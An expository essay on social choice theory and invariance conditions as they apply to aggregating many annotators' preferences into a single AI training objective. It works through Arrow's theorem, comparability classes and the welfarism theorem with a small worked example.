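# Which Invariance Assumptions Allow Many People's Preferences to Be Combined into One AI Objective

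## The problem of combining preferences, with an example

Social choice theory studies how a group can reach a single decision, or a single ranking of its options, when its members want different things. It covers elections, committee decisions and the measurement of social welfare. The field goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods. Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951 by asking which methods, if any, could meet all of a short list of requirements. Amartya Sen later widened Arrow's framework to include information about people's welfare. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) described the field's motivating question as how to reach cogent judgments about a society from its members' views and interests.

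Developers of AI systems now face a version of that question. An assistant that serves many people needs a single training objective, but the people who supply the judgments disagree. Any method of combining their judgments compares them somehow, if only by counting each person once. Social choice theorists make these comparisons explicit with invariance conditions. An invariance condition specifies which changes to the numbers representing people's preferences must leave the combined result the same. If a condition covers more changes, less of the information in the numbers can affect the result, so fewer methods of combining preferences satisfy it.

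### How disagreement reaches the objective

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt and two responses from a language model, and pick the better response. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. They then adjust the language model's policy, the probabilities with which it produces each possible response, to raise the expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point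 out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in scores can shift a great deal of probability if the penalty is weak.

The function r has no index for the annotator, so the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That may do little harm when a question has a right answer. But suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to z because they hold different values from the other 40. If these are the only two responses, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41, however strongly the 40 prefer z. Fitting the model therefore decides between conflicting values, and Halpern and colleagues accordingly class reward modelling as preference aggregation when annotators disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that when a reward model is trained on the pooled labels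 of unrepresentative contractors, the resulting policy optimises an implicit aggregation rule, which need not match society's preferences.

Some developers also train toward a constitution, a written list of principles for the model's behaviour. For example, Anthropic aimed the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, at the values in such a document. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that someone must still decide who has input into the principles and how to combine that input.

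People disagree widely even about how a chatbot should answer everyday requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 chatbot prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had written or selected most of the responses to differ along two dimensions of values, from secular to traditional and from self-expression to security. People within every country spread widely across both dimensions, but the English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, where they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

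*Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, a 2026 evaluation of Arabic-language responses, analyzes the 50 prompt-and-response pairs on which native Arabic annotators differed most. Every pair had received both the lowest rating, 1, and the highest, 5. In almost all cases both annotators had written coherent reasons, so carelessness does not explain these conflicts. The annotators were applying different criteria for what is culturally appropriate. One response to "Does God create evil?" drew ratings of 1, 5 and 5, which average to 3.7, a score that matches none of the annotators' opinions.

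### Three people and three answers

An invented example shows what a rule for handling disagreement has to do. Ann, Ben and Cat rate three ways an assistant could handle a contested question: answer directly and take a position, give a balanced account of the sides, or decline to answer. Higher numbers are better.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cat | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
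| Direct | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 36 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| Decline | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 60 |

The three columns of ratings form a utility profile, which lists each person's number for every option. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns each utility profile into an overall ranking of the options. The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of the numbers and puts direct first. Maximin ranks them by the worst-off person's number and puts balanced first. The Nash product multiplies people's gains over a fixed baseline, here 0, and also puts balanced first.

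Two further rules use only each person's ranking of the options, not the sizes of the numbers. Under majority voting, decline beats each rival by two votes to one, because Ben and Cat both rank it first. The Borda rule scores an option by the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Decline wins again with 2/3, against 1/2 for balanced and 1/3 for direct. Counting the earlier rules, each option wins under at least one reasonable rule.

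Real opinions can be easier to combine than this. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested political issues. Some answers argued for one side, some gave a paragraph to each, and some were the models' default replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, one-sided answers averaged about 0.75 from the people they agreed with and just under 0.5 from their opponents. Balanced answers averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. Adding the two sides' averages gives 1.37 for balanced answers and 1.22 for either kind of one-sided answer. Balanced answers also have the highest minimum, so the utilitarian rule and maximin both favor them, at least on these averages. On single issues, balance could still lose a lot of approval from one side. On abortion, conservatives' approval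 was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer from their own side.

Those averages already involve a comparison between people, because Stray and colleagues scored "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1 for every participant. They note that one side might approve less because it distrusts AI in general. If conservatives gave lower ratings for the same level of satisfaction, the two sides could have equal averages but unequal satisfaction, and we couldn't detect this from the ratings alone.

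### The basic conditions and Arrow's theorem

One can state the conditions any acceptable rule should meet instead of arguing for a favourite rule. The conditions below follow the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give a ranking for every possible utility profile, since nobody knows in advance what people will want.
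- Weak Pareto: if everyone's number for one option is higher than for another, the overall ranking must put the first option above the second.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Anonymity: exchanging the names on the columns must make no difference. If Ann had Cat's numbers and Cat had Ann's, the ranking would stay as it was.

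Anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship. A weighted sum that counts Ann twice has no dictator, but it is not anonymous.

Arrow used rankings rather than utility numbers. In his framework, each person contributes only an order of the options, from best to worst with ties allowed, and independence applies to those orders. Although each of his conditions seems mild on its own, he proved in 1951 that with more than two options and at least two people, no rule of this kind can always produce a ranking while satisfying unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship.

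Majority voting respects independence, but it sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every option loses to another. The Borda rule always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. In the example involving Ann, it places decline above balanced. If Ann came to dislike direct answers enough to rank them between balanced and decline, the Borda scores of balanced and decline would be equal, even though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

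Giving up independence allows many rules, and they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

The other way out is to use more information, as Sen did. Once the inputs are utility profiles, the utilitarian rule and maximin both satisfy every condition on the list, including anonymity. The Nash product does not meet unrestricted domain in any sensible form, because it would rank two people who are both 5 below the baseline (a product of 25) above two people who are both 4 above it (a product of 16). Arrow would have rejected Sen's approach. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, he regarded utility as "a psychic magnitude" in one individual's mind and saw no sense in adding it to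 another's. In his view, people might well have stronger and weaker preferences, but no one could say how strong Ann's preference must be to make up for Ben's opposite one. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we know the relative strengths of each person's own preferences but cannot make any comparison across people.

### Halving Ann's numbers

Halving Ann's ratings from 12, 4 and 2 to 6, 2 and 1 preserves both her order of the options and her relative intensities. The step from balanced to direct is still four times the step from decline to balanced (8 against 2 before, 4 against 1 now). With Ben's and Cat's ratings unchanged, the sums fall from 16 to 10 for direct, from 12 to 10 for balanced and from 13 to 12 for decline, so the utilitarian rule now picks decline instead of direct.

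Moving from decline to direct gives Ann 10 points, while Ben loses 2 and Cat loses 5, for a net gain of 3. After the halving, Ann gains only 5 and the others still lose 7, for a net loss of 2. Direct wins if Ann's original numbers are multiplied by any factor above 0.7, and decline wins if the factor is lower. The assistant's behaviour therefore depends on a factor that neither Ann's ranking nor the relative intensities of her preferences can determine.

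Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor would be harmless, like converting a whole set of lengths from centimetres to inches. Halving only Ann's numbers is like converting just one of the lengths, except that we have no equivalent of a ruler for detecting the mistake.

Other rules rely on different features of the numbers, so their choices survive the halving but change under other adjustments. Maximin still picks balanced after the halving, because the lowest numbers become 1, 2 and 1. Tripling Ann's original ratings makes it pick decline, which then has the highest minimum, at 5. The Nash product also still picks balanced when Ann's numbers are halved, because every product halves with them. Adding 10 to each of her original ratings switches its choice to decline, with a product of 360 against 224 for balanced and 66 for direct. The same addition leaves the utilitarian choice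 unchanged, because every sum rises by 10.

Such rewritings never change the result of majority voting or the Borda rule, because both use only each person's ranking of the options and leave out all other information, including how strong the preferences are. If Ann rated direct at 1,200 because a straight answer would save her from ruin, both rules would still choose decline.

The numbers 12, 4 and 2 fit everything Ann could report about the three options, but so do 6, 2 and 1, so asking her to compare the options more carefully won't show which set is right. Choosing between them requires a link between her unit and Ben's and Cat's, which could come from a fact about the three people or a decision about how to treat them. The invariance conditions specify which links of this kind we are willing to assume, and therefore which rules for combining preferences remain possible.

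### What the numbers might measure

Whether such a tie exists depends partly on what the ratings measure. A preference is what someone wants or would choose, for whatever reason. Welfare is how well someone's own life goes. A moral judgment is a view about what would be right or best, all things considered. The three often differ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of users who say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. The sum of their answers may be a fair guide to their immediate enjoyment, but it is a poor guide to whether developers should build the model, because nobody asked the users about the copyright holders' claims.

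Arrow's doubts have the most force if the numbers record preferences. Election organisers seldom learn more than the voters' rankings, and giving each voter the same influence has an obvious appeal in itself. One can also impose a common scale by treating everyone's favourite option as equally good for them and everyone's least favourite as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the old objection that this equates a modest person who is content with cheap food with a person whom only caviar will satisfy. Whether that is fair is a moral question, and anyone who adopts the scale assumes an answer without arguing for it.

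Comparisons of welfare are more familiar. To show that some are possible, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives an example most people would accept, that one person's severe illness outweighs the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask. Similarly, if Ann needs the direct answer for a medical decision while Ben and Cat are only curious, halving her numbers misdescribes the situation. How easily welfare can be compared depends on the theory of welfare, because private feelings are hard to compare, while health, income or the ability to do certain things leave public evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that any such comparison needs a normative justification, which the mathematics of utility does not provide.

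Moral judgments call for a different sort of comparison. If Ann holds that the assistant ought to answer directly, her reliability might be a reason to give her more weight, but the strength of her conviction is not obviously one. Condorcet proved that when people judge a question of fact independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. When judgments are expressed as grades, it is also hard to tell whether Ann's 12 and Cat's 6 come from the same standard or from a lenient grader and a strict one.

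Annotators' work in RLHF is mostly closer to judgment than to the other two. Developers ask which response is more helpful or less harmful, and seldom which one the annotator would like to receive. That weakens the case for simply adding up the answers as though they were amounts of welfare. For instance, if most annotators fail to notice a kind of discrimination, their combined answers won't reflect it either, which is a reason to give more weight to the people it harms, who may know more about it.

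The answers may also fall short of all three. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without holding a stable view. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Even consistent annotators' ratings may measure different things, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. For such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues propose rewriting the question before combining the answers.

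## What the numbers can mean: the classes of measurement and comparison

Ann's ratings of 12, 4 and 2 may carry the same information as 6, 2 and 1, depending on what we take the numbers to measure. Each invariance condition is one possible account of what they measure, stated as a set of permitted rewritings.

### Permitted rewritings

A rewriting consists of one function for each person, φ₁ to φₙ, and replaces person i's number u with φᵢ(u). Every function is increasing, so a rewriting never reverses anyone's own order of the options. A social welfare functional satisfies the invariance condition for a set Φ of permitted rewritings if applying any rewriting in Φ to any profile leaves the functional's ranking of the options unchanged.

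*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains that Φ must contain the rewriting that changes nothing, the reverse of every rewriting in it, and the result of applying any two in turn. The profiles then divide into separate groups. Profiles in the same group carry the same information, so a rule must give them all the same ranking. A statement about the numbers is meaningful, in the technical sense, if within each group it is either true of every profile or false of every profile. For example, suppose Ann's number for direct is 12 and Ben's is 3. The statement "Ann's number for direct is higher than Ben's" is meaningless if we may halve Ann's numbers as often as we like without changing Ben's, because three halvings bring her 12 down to 1.5, which is below his 3.

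Sen introduced this method in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Arrow had defined a rule as using only people's orderings, which excluded comparisons between people. Sen stated that exclusion as a separate invariance condition, which he could then weaken while keeping Arrow's other requirements. In his Nobel lecture, Sen recalls the worry that comparisons among many people would be "a riot of confusing (and possibly confused) ideas", and answers that invariance conditions make them exact. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* credits him with opening a new field by showing how the possible rules depend on the assumption about comparability.

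Permitting more rewritings makes the groups of equivalent profiles larger, so fewer statements stay meaningful and a rule can give different rankings in fewer cases. A formula in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) illustrates the scale. With three people, three options and no ties among the nine numbers, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 groups if only each person's own order counts. If the order of all nine numbers counts, so that we can also say who is better off than whom, there are 9! = 362,880.

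*Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies the theory to automatic control of systems with many users, bases the choice of Φ on which features of the data the designer trusts. Rewriting the data in a way that preserves those features should not change the decision. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) interprets the same conditions as assumptions about reporting. Each person transforms an underlying utility when reporting a number, and each condition limits how much those transformations can differ between people. This interpretation fits annotators well, since one may mark everything a point lower than another, or use only the middle of the scale.

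### The classes

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), an early comparison of these conditions, gave most of them abbreviations. Sen's abbreviations are more common, and Christian List uses them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For the two ratio scales, the table uses the notation from d'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 chapter, which shows how the numbers may be rewritten. In the formulas, a and b are constants, and a is above zero. A subscript i means that the constant or function may differ from person to person. Without it, everyone has the same one.

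| Class | u may become | A statement that keeps its meaning | Sen and List | d’Aspremont and Gevers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(u) | Ann prefers direct to balanced | ONC | ON |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢu + bᵢ | Ann's step from balanced to direct is four times her step from decline to balanced | CNC | CN |
| Ordinal, level comparable | φ(u) | Under direct, Ann is better off than Cat | OLC | CO |
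| Cardinal, unit comparable | au + bᵢ | Moving from decline to direct, Ann gains twice what Cat loses | CUC | IOU |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | au + b | Both of the two statements above | CFC | CC |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | au | Under direct, Ann's welfare is four times Ben's | RFC (List) | Inv(bUᵢ) |
| Ratio scale, non-comparable | aᵢu | Direct is three times as good for Ann as balanced | none | Inv(bᵢUᵢ) |
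| Shared zero only | φᵢ(u), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | Ann is above the zero line | ONC+0 (List) | none |

Arrow assumes ordinal non-comparability. Under this assumption, we can replace Ann's 12, 4 and 2 with 1,000, 4 and 3.9, and keep Ben's and Cat's numbers the same, without changing the information about anyone's preferences.

Under cardinal non-comparability, each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale with its own zero and unit. The usual way to build such a scale, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask the person about gambles. Suppose Ann finds the balanced answer exactly as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of direct and an 80% chance of decline. Her number for balanced must then lie a fifth of the way from decline to direct. If decline is 2 and direct is 12, for example, balanced is 4. We can't infer from her answer how far apart decline and direct are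 on Ben's scale.

Level comparability applies the same function to everyone's numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare a non-comparable profile to a set of separate contour maps with the uphill directions marked, and level comparability to joining the contour lines across the maps. The joined maps still show no heights. Squaring all nine numbers, for example, keeps their order, but Ann's upper step, from balanced to direct, grows from four times her lower step to more than ten times. Level comparability therefore does not preserve strength of preference, even within one person.

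Under unit comparability, people's utilities share a unit but not a zero, so gains and losses can be compared between people but levels cannot. Similarly, climbers whose altimeters all read in metres but were set to zero in different places can compare how far they have climbed but not how high they are. d'Aspremont and Gevers think this assumption may appeal to someone who wants to allow as little comparison between people as possible. Measuring everyone's utility in dollars does not guarantee a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) considers money-metric utilities, which measure an outcome by the money a person would need, at fixed prices, to be equally well off. These utilities may lack a common unit even when the fixed prices are the same for everyone.

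Full comparability lets us rewrite the numbers only as we would convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the same conversion for everyone. It also makes the size of the gaps between people meaningful. Ann leads Cat by 11 under direct, Cat leads Ann by 4 under decline, and no permitted rewriting changes the ratio of 11 to 4. But Roberts points out that we still cannot tell a society in abject poverty from one of unlimited riches, because we may add the same constant to every number. In 1977 d’Aspremont and Gevers considered full comparability the only natural assumption once an observer makes comparisons at all. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) warns, however, that designers often assume it unwittingly, with unintended effects on fairness. We need full comparability for the previous section's survey of political answers if we want to use both the sum of the two sides'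 approval and the lower of the two, because the sum requires a common unit and the minimum requires comparable levels.

A ratio scale also fixes the zero, for instance at a level of welfare that marks an independent norm. If everyone's numbers must be rescaled by the same multiplier, we can say that Ann is four times as well off as Ben under direct. Such statements make the most sense when all the numbers have the same sign. d'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of two branches of a firm, one making a profit and one a loss, whose results have no sensible ratio.

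If each person has a separate multiplier, the comparison between Ann and Ben is lost. The textbook name "non-comparable" is slightly misleading, though, because everyone still shares the same zero, as d'Aspremont and Gevers stress. Separate ratio scales arise naturally when the numbers are gains over a baseline, since subtracting the baseline cancels each person's bᵢ and leaves only the multiplier aᵢ. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses this to get from cardinal non-comparability to a weighted Nash product.

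Adding 10 to Ann's ratings changed the Nash winner earlier because the baseline stayed at 0 while her ratings rose. If the baseline had been a fourth option that Ann rated 0, such as the assistant's current behaviour, it would have risen to 10 along with the rest, and her gains would still be 12, 4 and 2. But the ranking of direct and decline would then depend on people's ratings of the baseline option, which violates independence.

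A shared zero alone is a much weaker assumption. We may stretch each person's numbers in any way that leaves zero in place, so we can compare people only by who is above zero and who is below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule that uses just this information. The rule prefers the option with fewer people below zero and lets one fixed person break ties. Suppose a rating of 2.5 marks an acceptable answer in the example, and we move the zero there. Cat is then below zero under direct, Ann is below zero under decline, and nobody is below zero under balanced, so balanced wins.

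The table omits some classes. One, between level and full comparability, preserves the order of all the gaps between numbers but not their ratios. It lets 1, 2, 4 become 1, 2, 5, because the gap from 2 to 4 was already larger than the gap from 1 to 2. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) also describes a translation scale, which permits only adding one constant to everyone's numbers, so a difference of 3 remains a difference of 3.

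### A shift and a logarithm

A rule violates an invariance condition if even one permitted rewriting changes its ranking on one profile. Two rewritings of the example distinguish the utilitarian rule from maximin. The first subtracts 10 from each of Ann's numbers, leaving her with 2 for direct, −6 for balanced and −8 for decline. The second replaces all nine original numbers with their base-2 logarithms.

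| Option | Sum | Lowest | Sum, Ann less 10 | Lowest, Ann less 10 | Sum of logarithms | Lowest logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Balanced | 12 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Decline | 13 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 5.91 | 1 |

Unit comparability permits the subtraction, because everyone's unit stays the same. Every sum falls by 10, so the utilitarian order is still direct, decline, balanced. The maximin choice changes from balanced to direct, because Ann is now the worst-off person under both of the other options and direct is the one she likes best. If her scores fell only because she graded more harshly, her grading style would have given her control of the assistant.

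The logarithm is an increasing function and all nine numbers are positive, so level comparability lets us take logarithms as long as we do so for everyone. The lowest number for each option stays the lowest, and maximin still picks balanced. But the utilitarian choice changes from direct to balanced. In the original numbers, Ann gains 8 points and Cat loses 3 when we move from balanced to direct. In base-2 logarithms, where each doubling adds 1, Ann gains about 1.58 and Cat loses 2. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the new utilitarian ranking is the same as the ranking by the Nash product with a baseline of 0.

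Neither class therefore contains the other. Level comparability rules out the subtraction, which moves Ann relative to Ben and Cat, and unit comparability rules out the logarithm, which changes the relative sizes of gains. Full comparability rules out both transformations, so it allows both the utilitarian rule and maximin, and choosing between them requires other conditions.

### Two assumptions that add nothing

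D'Aspremont and Gevers, developing an observation of Sen's, proved that a rule satisfying independence meets cardinal non-comparability if and only if it meets ordinal non-comparability. This holds even though only cardinal non-comparability keeps the strength of each person's preferences.

A short proof in Blackorby and Bossert uses the fact that a straight line can pass through any two points. Suppose we square Ann's numbers, so that her 12 for direct becomes 144 and her 4 for balanced becomes 16. Cardinal non-comparability does not permit squaring, but it does permit 16u − 48, which also turns 12 into 144 and 4 into 16. The two rewritings differ only on decline, which becomes 4 under squaring and −16 under the straight line. Independence requires that her number for decline not affect the ranking of direct and balanced. Since the straight line leaves the ranking of that pair unchanged,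 squaring must do so too.

The same construction works for every increasing function and every pair of options, with a different line for each person. The slope is always positive because the function is increasing. If someone rates both options equally, a shift is enough. Comparing the strengths of one person's preferences takes at least three of that person's numbers, but under independence the rule can use only two at a time. That is why Arrow's impossibility still held when Sen added strength of preference without comparisons between people.

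If there are four or more options, it does not help to loosen independence so that the ranking of any three options may depend on people's numbers for all three but on no others. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt an argument by Julian Blau to show that this looser requirement implies the strict one. If two profiles agree about options x and y, a third can copy the first on x, y and c, and the second on x, y and d. By the looser requirement, the rule must rank x and y in the third profile as it does in the first, and also as it does in the second, so it must rank them the same way in the first two. A rule that uses strengths of preference without comparing people has to break independence more thoroughly, for example by rescaling each person's numbers by that person's best and worst options.

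The other collapse concerns an assumption that the table leaves out, the reverse of unit comparability, in which people have a common zero but separate units. d’Aspremont and Gevers call this IUM and write the permitted rewriting as a + bᵢu, where the shift a is the same for everyone and each person has a separate multiplier bᵢ. They prove that IUM is equivalent to cardinal non-comparability, even without independence.

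Four permitted steps can subtract 10 from Ann's numbers alone, by adding 10 to everyone's numbers, halving Ann's, subtracting 10 from everyone's, and doubling Ann's. Her 12 goes to 22, 11, 1 and finally 2, while Ben's and Cat's numbers return to where they started. No step may change the overall ranking, so the whole sequence may not change it either. Similar sequences can shift anyone's numbers by any amount, so the supposedly common zero places no restriction on the rule. In their later chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Avinash Dixit with pointing out the underlying defect, which is that reversing one of these rewritings generally requires a different shift for each person, so the set lacks the reversals that a proper class needs. A shared zero is informative only if something fixes its position. Separate ratio scales avoid the problem because their zeros can't move.

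### Comparisons within a range

The classes in the table treat each kind of comparison as either exact or impossible. Sen also allowed for partial comparability. His example is Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. We can accept that without knowing how many units of Nero's pleasure equal one unit of a citizen's suffering.

One way to apply the idea is to allow a range of multipliers and accept only the rankings that hold throughout it. Suppose Ben and Cat share a unit, but we are unsure of the factor k that would put Ann's numbers on the same scale. The sums are then 12k + 4 for direct, 4k + 8 for balanced and 2k + 11 for decline. If we are confident that k lies between 0.8 and 1.25, direct comes first and balanced last throughout that range. If we are confident only that k lies between 0.6 and 1.2, balanced still comes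 last, but whether direct or decline comes first depends on k.

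## Which rules each assumption permits

An invariance condition excludes few rules by itself. A rule that always gave the same ranking, with declining first, would satisfy every condition in the previous section's table, because rewriting people's ratings could not change its ranking. The strong results come from combining an invariance condition with unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and anonymity. These conditions are awkward to work with directly because they constrain a rule across all possible profiles, but the welfarism theorem reduces the problem to ranking lists of numbers.

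### The welfarism theorem

A utility vector lists everyone's numbers for one option. The vectors in the running example, in the order Ann, Ben, Cat, are (12, 3, 1) for direct, (4, 4, 4) for balanced and (2, 5, 6) for decline. Pareto indifference is the condition that two options with the same vector are equally good.

If a rule has an unrestricted domain and there are at least three options, it satisfies Pareto indifference and independence if and only if it follows one fixed ranking of utility vectors in every profile. According to Blackorby and Bossert, this theorem is implicit in d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 paper, and Peter Hammond made it explicit in a 1979 paper.

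Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove the theorem by carrying a comparison from one pair of options to another. If a rule ranks x above y in a profile where x has the vector u and y has the vector v, we must show that it ranks z above w in any other profile where z has u and w has v. Starting from the original profile, we first give z the vector u as well. By independence x still ranks above y, and by Pareto indifference z is as good as x, so z ranks above y. We then give w the vector v, which makes w as good as y, so z ranks above w. Since z and w have the same vectors in the other profile, independence means that z ranks above w there too. If the two pairs share an option that would need both vectors at once, a spare option can take one of them for a step, which is why the theorem needs at least three options.

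If a rule ranks direct above decline in the example, it must therefore rank (12, 3, 1) above (2, 5, 6) wherever the two vectors occur. On another question, declining might have the vector (12, 3, 1) and a balanced answer (2, 5, 6), and the rule would have to prefer declining. Because the ranking depends only on the vectors, an answer's truth or its respect for someone's rights can affect the ranking only by changing someone's number.

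Blackorby and Bossert defend this with the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that one option can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, they argue, a society might make "empty gestures" that help nobody. The defence is strongest if the numbers measure everything that matters to people, so it is weaker for annotators' ratings of helpfulness, which leave a lot out.

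Arrow assumed weak Pareto instead of Pareto indifference, and Roberts proved a version of the theorem for that case in 1980. Roberts's version gives a continuous function W of utility vectors such that an option with a higher W always ranks higher, but options with equal W may rank either way. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found that Roberts's continuity assumption was slightly too weak. His counterexample has two people and a function that jumps where both have zero utility. The repaired theorem covers any rule whose ranking stays the same when we add the same constant to everyone's utilities. This includes the rules permitted under non-comparability and under unit, level and full comparability. The theorem does not cover ratio scales on which utilities can change sign.

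### Without comparisons, one person decides

For Ann and Cat alone, the option direct has the vector (12, 1) and decline has (2, 6), with Ann's number first, so Ann prefers direct and Cat prefers decline. Without comparisons between people, we may rescale each person's numbers separately. Dividing Ann's by 10 and multiplying Cat's by 100 gives (1.2, 100) and (0.2, 600). Direct originally gave Ann 10 points more than decline and Cat 5 fewer. Now it gives Ann 1 more and Cat 500 fewer, but the ranking of the two options has to stay the same.

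Separate rescaling can turn this conflict into any other in which Ann prefers one vector and Cat the other, because a rising straight line can map any two of a person's numbers to any other two in the same order. All conflicts between them must therefore have the same outcome, whether that is a win for Ann, a win for Cat, or a tie.

Conflicts can't all be ties. If they were, (0, 1) would tie with both (1, 0) and (2, 0.5), because Ann and Cat disagree about each pair. Then (1, 0) and (2, 0.5) would tie with each other, although both people prefer (2, 0.5), which violates weak Pareto. So one person wins every conflict. If that person is Ann, her preference also decides when Cat is indifferent, for example between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The vector (1, 0) beats (0.5, 1) because Ann wins conflicts, and (0.5, 1) beats (0, 0) because both people prefer it. So (1, 0) beats (0, 0), as Ann prefers, and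 she is a dictator.

An anonymous rule that follows one ranking of vectors must treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equal, because exchanging the two people's numbers turns each vector into the other. Since ties are impossible, no anonymous rule remains.

Arrow's and Sen's results extend this to any finite number of people. With unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, either form of non-comparability leaves only dictatorships. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, someone else's preference can decide. Blackorby and Bossert's version of the theorem rules this out if the rule is also continuous, so that tiny changes in the numbers cannot reverse a strict ranking. The group is then indifferent whenever the dictator is.

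Dropping weak Pareto does not help much. D'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 chapter describes a 1995 theorem by Krause on the rules this permits. Such a rule can ignore some people and, in a fixed order of priority, follow others and do the opposite of what the rest want. If we also require that rearranging a vector's entries leaves it equally good, all vectors tie.

Majority voting avoids dictatorship, but its rankings can be inconsistent. With two people, it treats every conflict as a tie, so it ties (0, 1) with both (1, 0) and (2, 0.5) but ranks (2, 0.5) above (1, 0). The Borda rule is consistent, but its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. D'Aspremont and Gevers think neither rule is suitable for judging whether an outcome is fair. They imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake, where one gets less than a third and the other two share the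 rest equally. Both rules rank such a division higher the less the poorest person gets, because the other two people both benefit when that person's share shrinks.

### A common unit leads to the sum

Under strong Pareto, one option is at least as good as another if it leaves nobody worse off, and strictly better if it also leaves somebody better off. This condition includes Pareto indifference, so together with independence it gives the welfarism theorem. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that only the utilitarian rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and unit comparability on an unrestricted domain. They adapted the proof from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

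The first step of the proof is to show that two vectors with equal sums tie. Anonymity lets us rearrange the numbers within a vector, so we can sort both vectors from lowest to highest. Unit comparability lets us add a different amount to each person's numbers, as long as we add the same amount for that person in both vectors. So at each position, we can subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both.

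The vectors (6, 2) and (3, 5) both add up to 8. Sorting gives (2, 6) and (3, 5). Subtracting 2 from both first entries and 5 from both second entries leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 1) twice, so the original vectors must tie. With n people, at most n rounds of sorting and subtracting reduce any two vectors with equal sums to zeros, because each round produces at least one new position where both vectors have a zero.

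For unequal sums, we raise everyone in the lower vector by the same amount until the sums match. In the running example, direct has a sum of 16 and decline has 13, so we add 1 to each person's number for decline to get (3, 6, 7). This vector ties with direct's, as sorting and subtracting confirms:

| Step | Direct | Decline, plus 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (12, 3, 1) | (3, 6, 7) |
| Sort | (1, 3, 12) | (3, 6, 7) |
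| Subtract 1, 3 and 7 | (0, 0, 5) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 3 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

Everyone is better off with the raised numbers than with the original ones for decline, so by strong Pareto direct ranks above decline.

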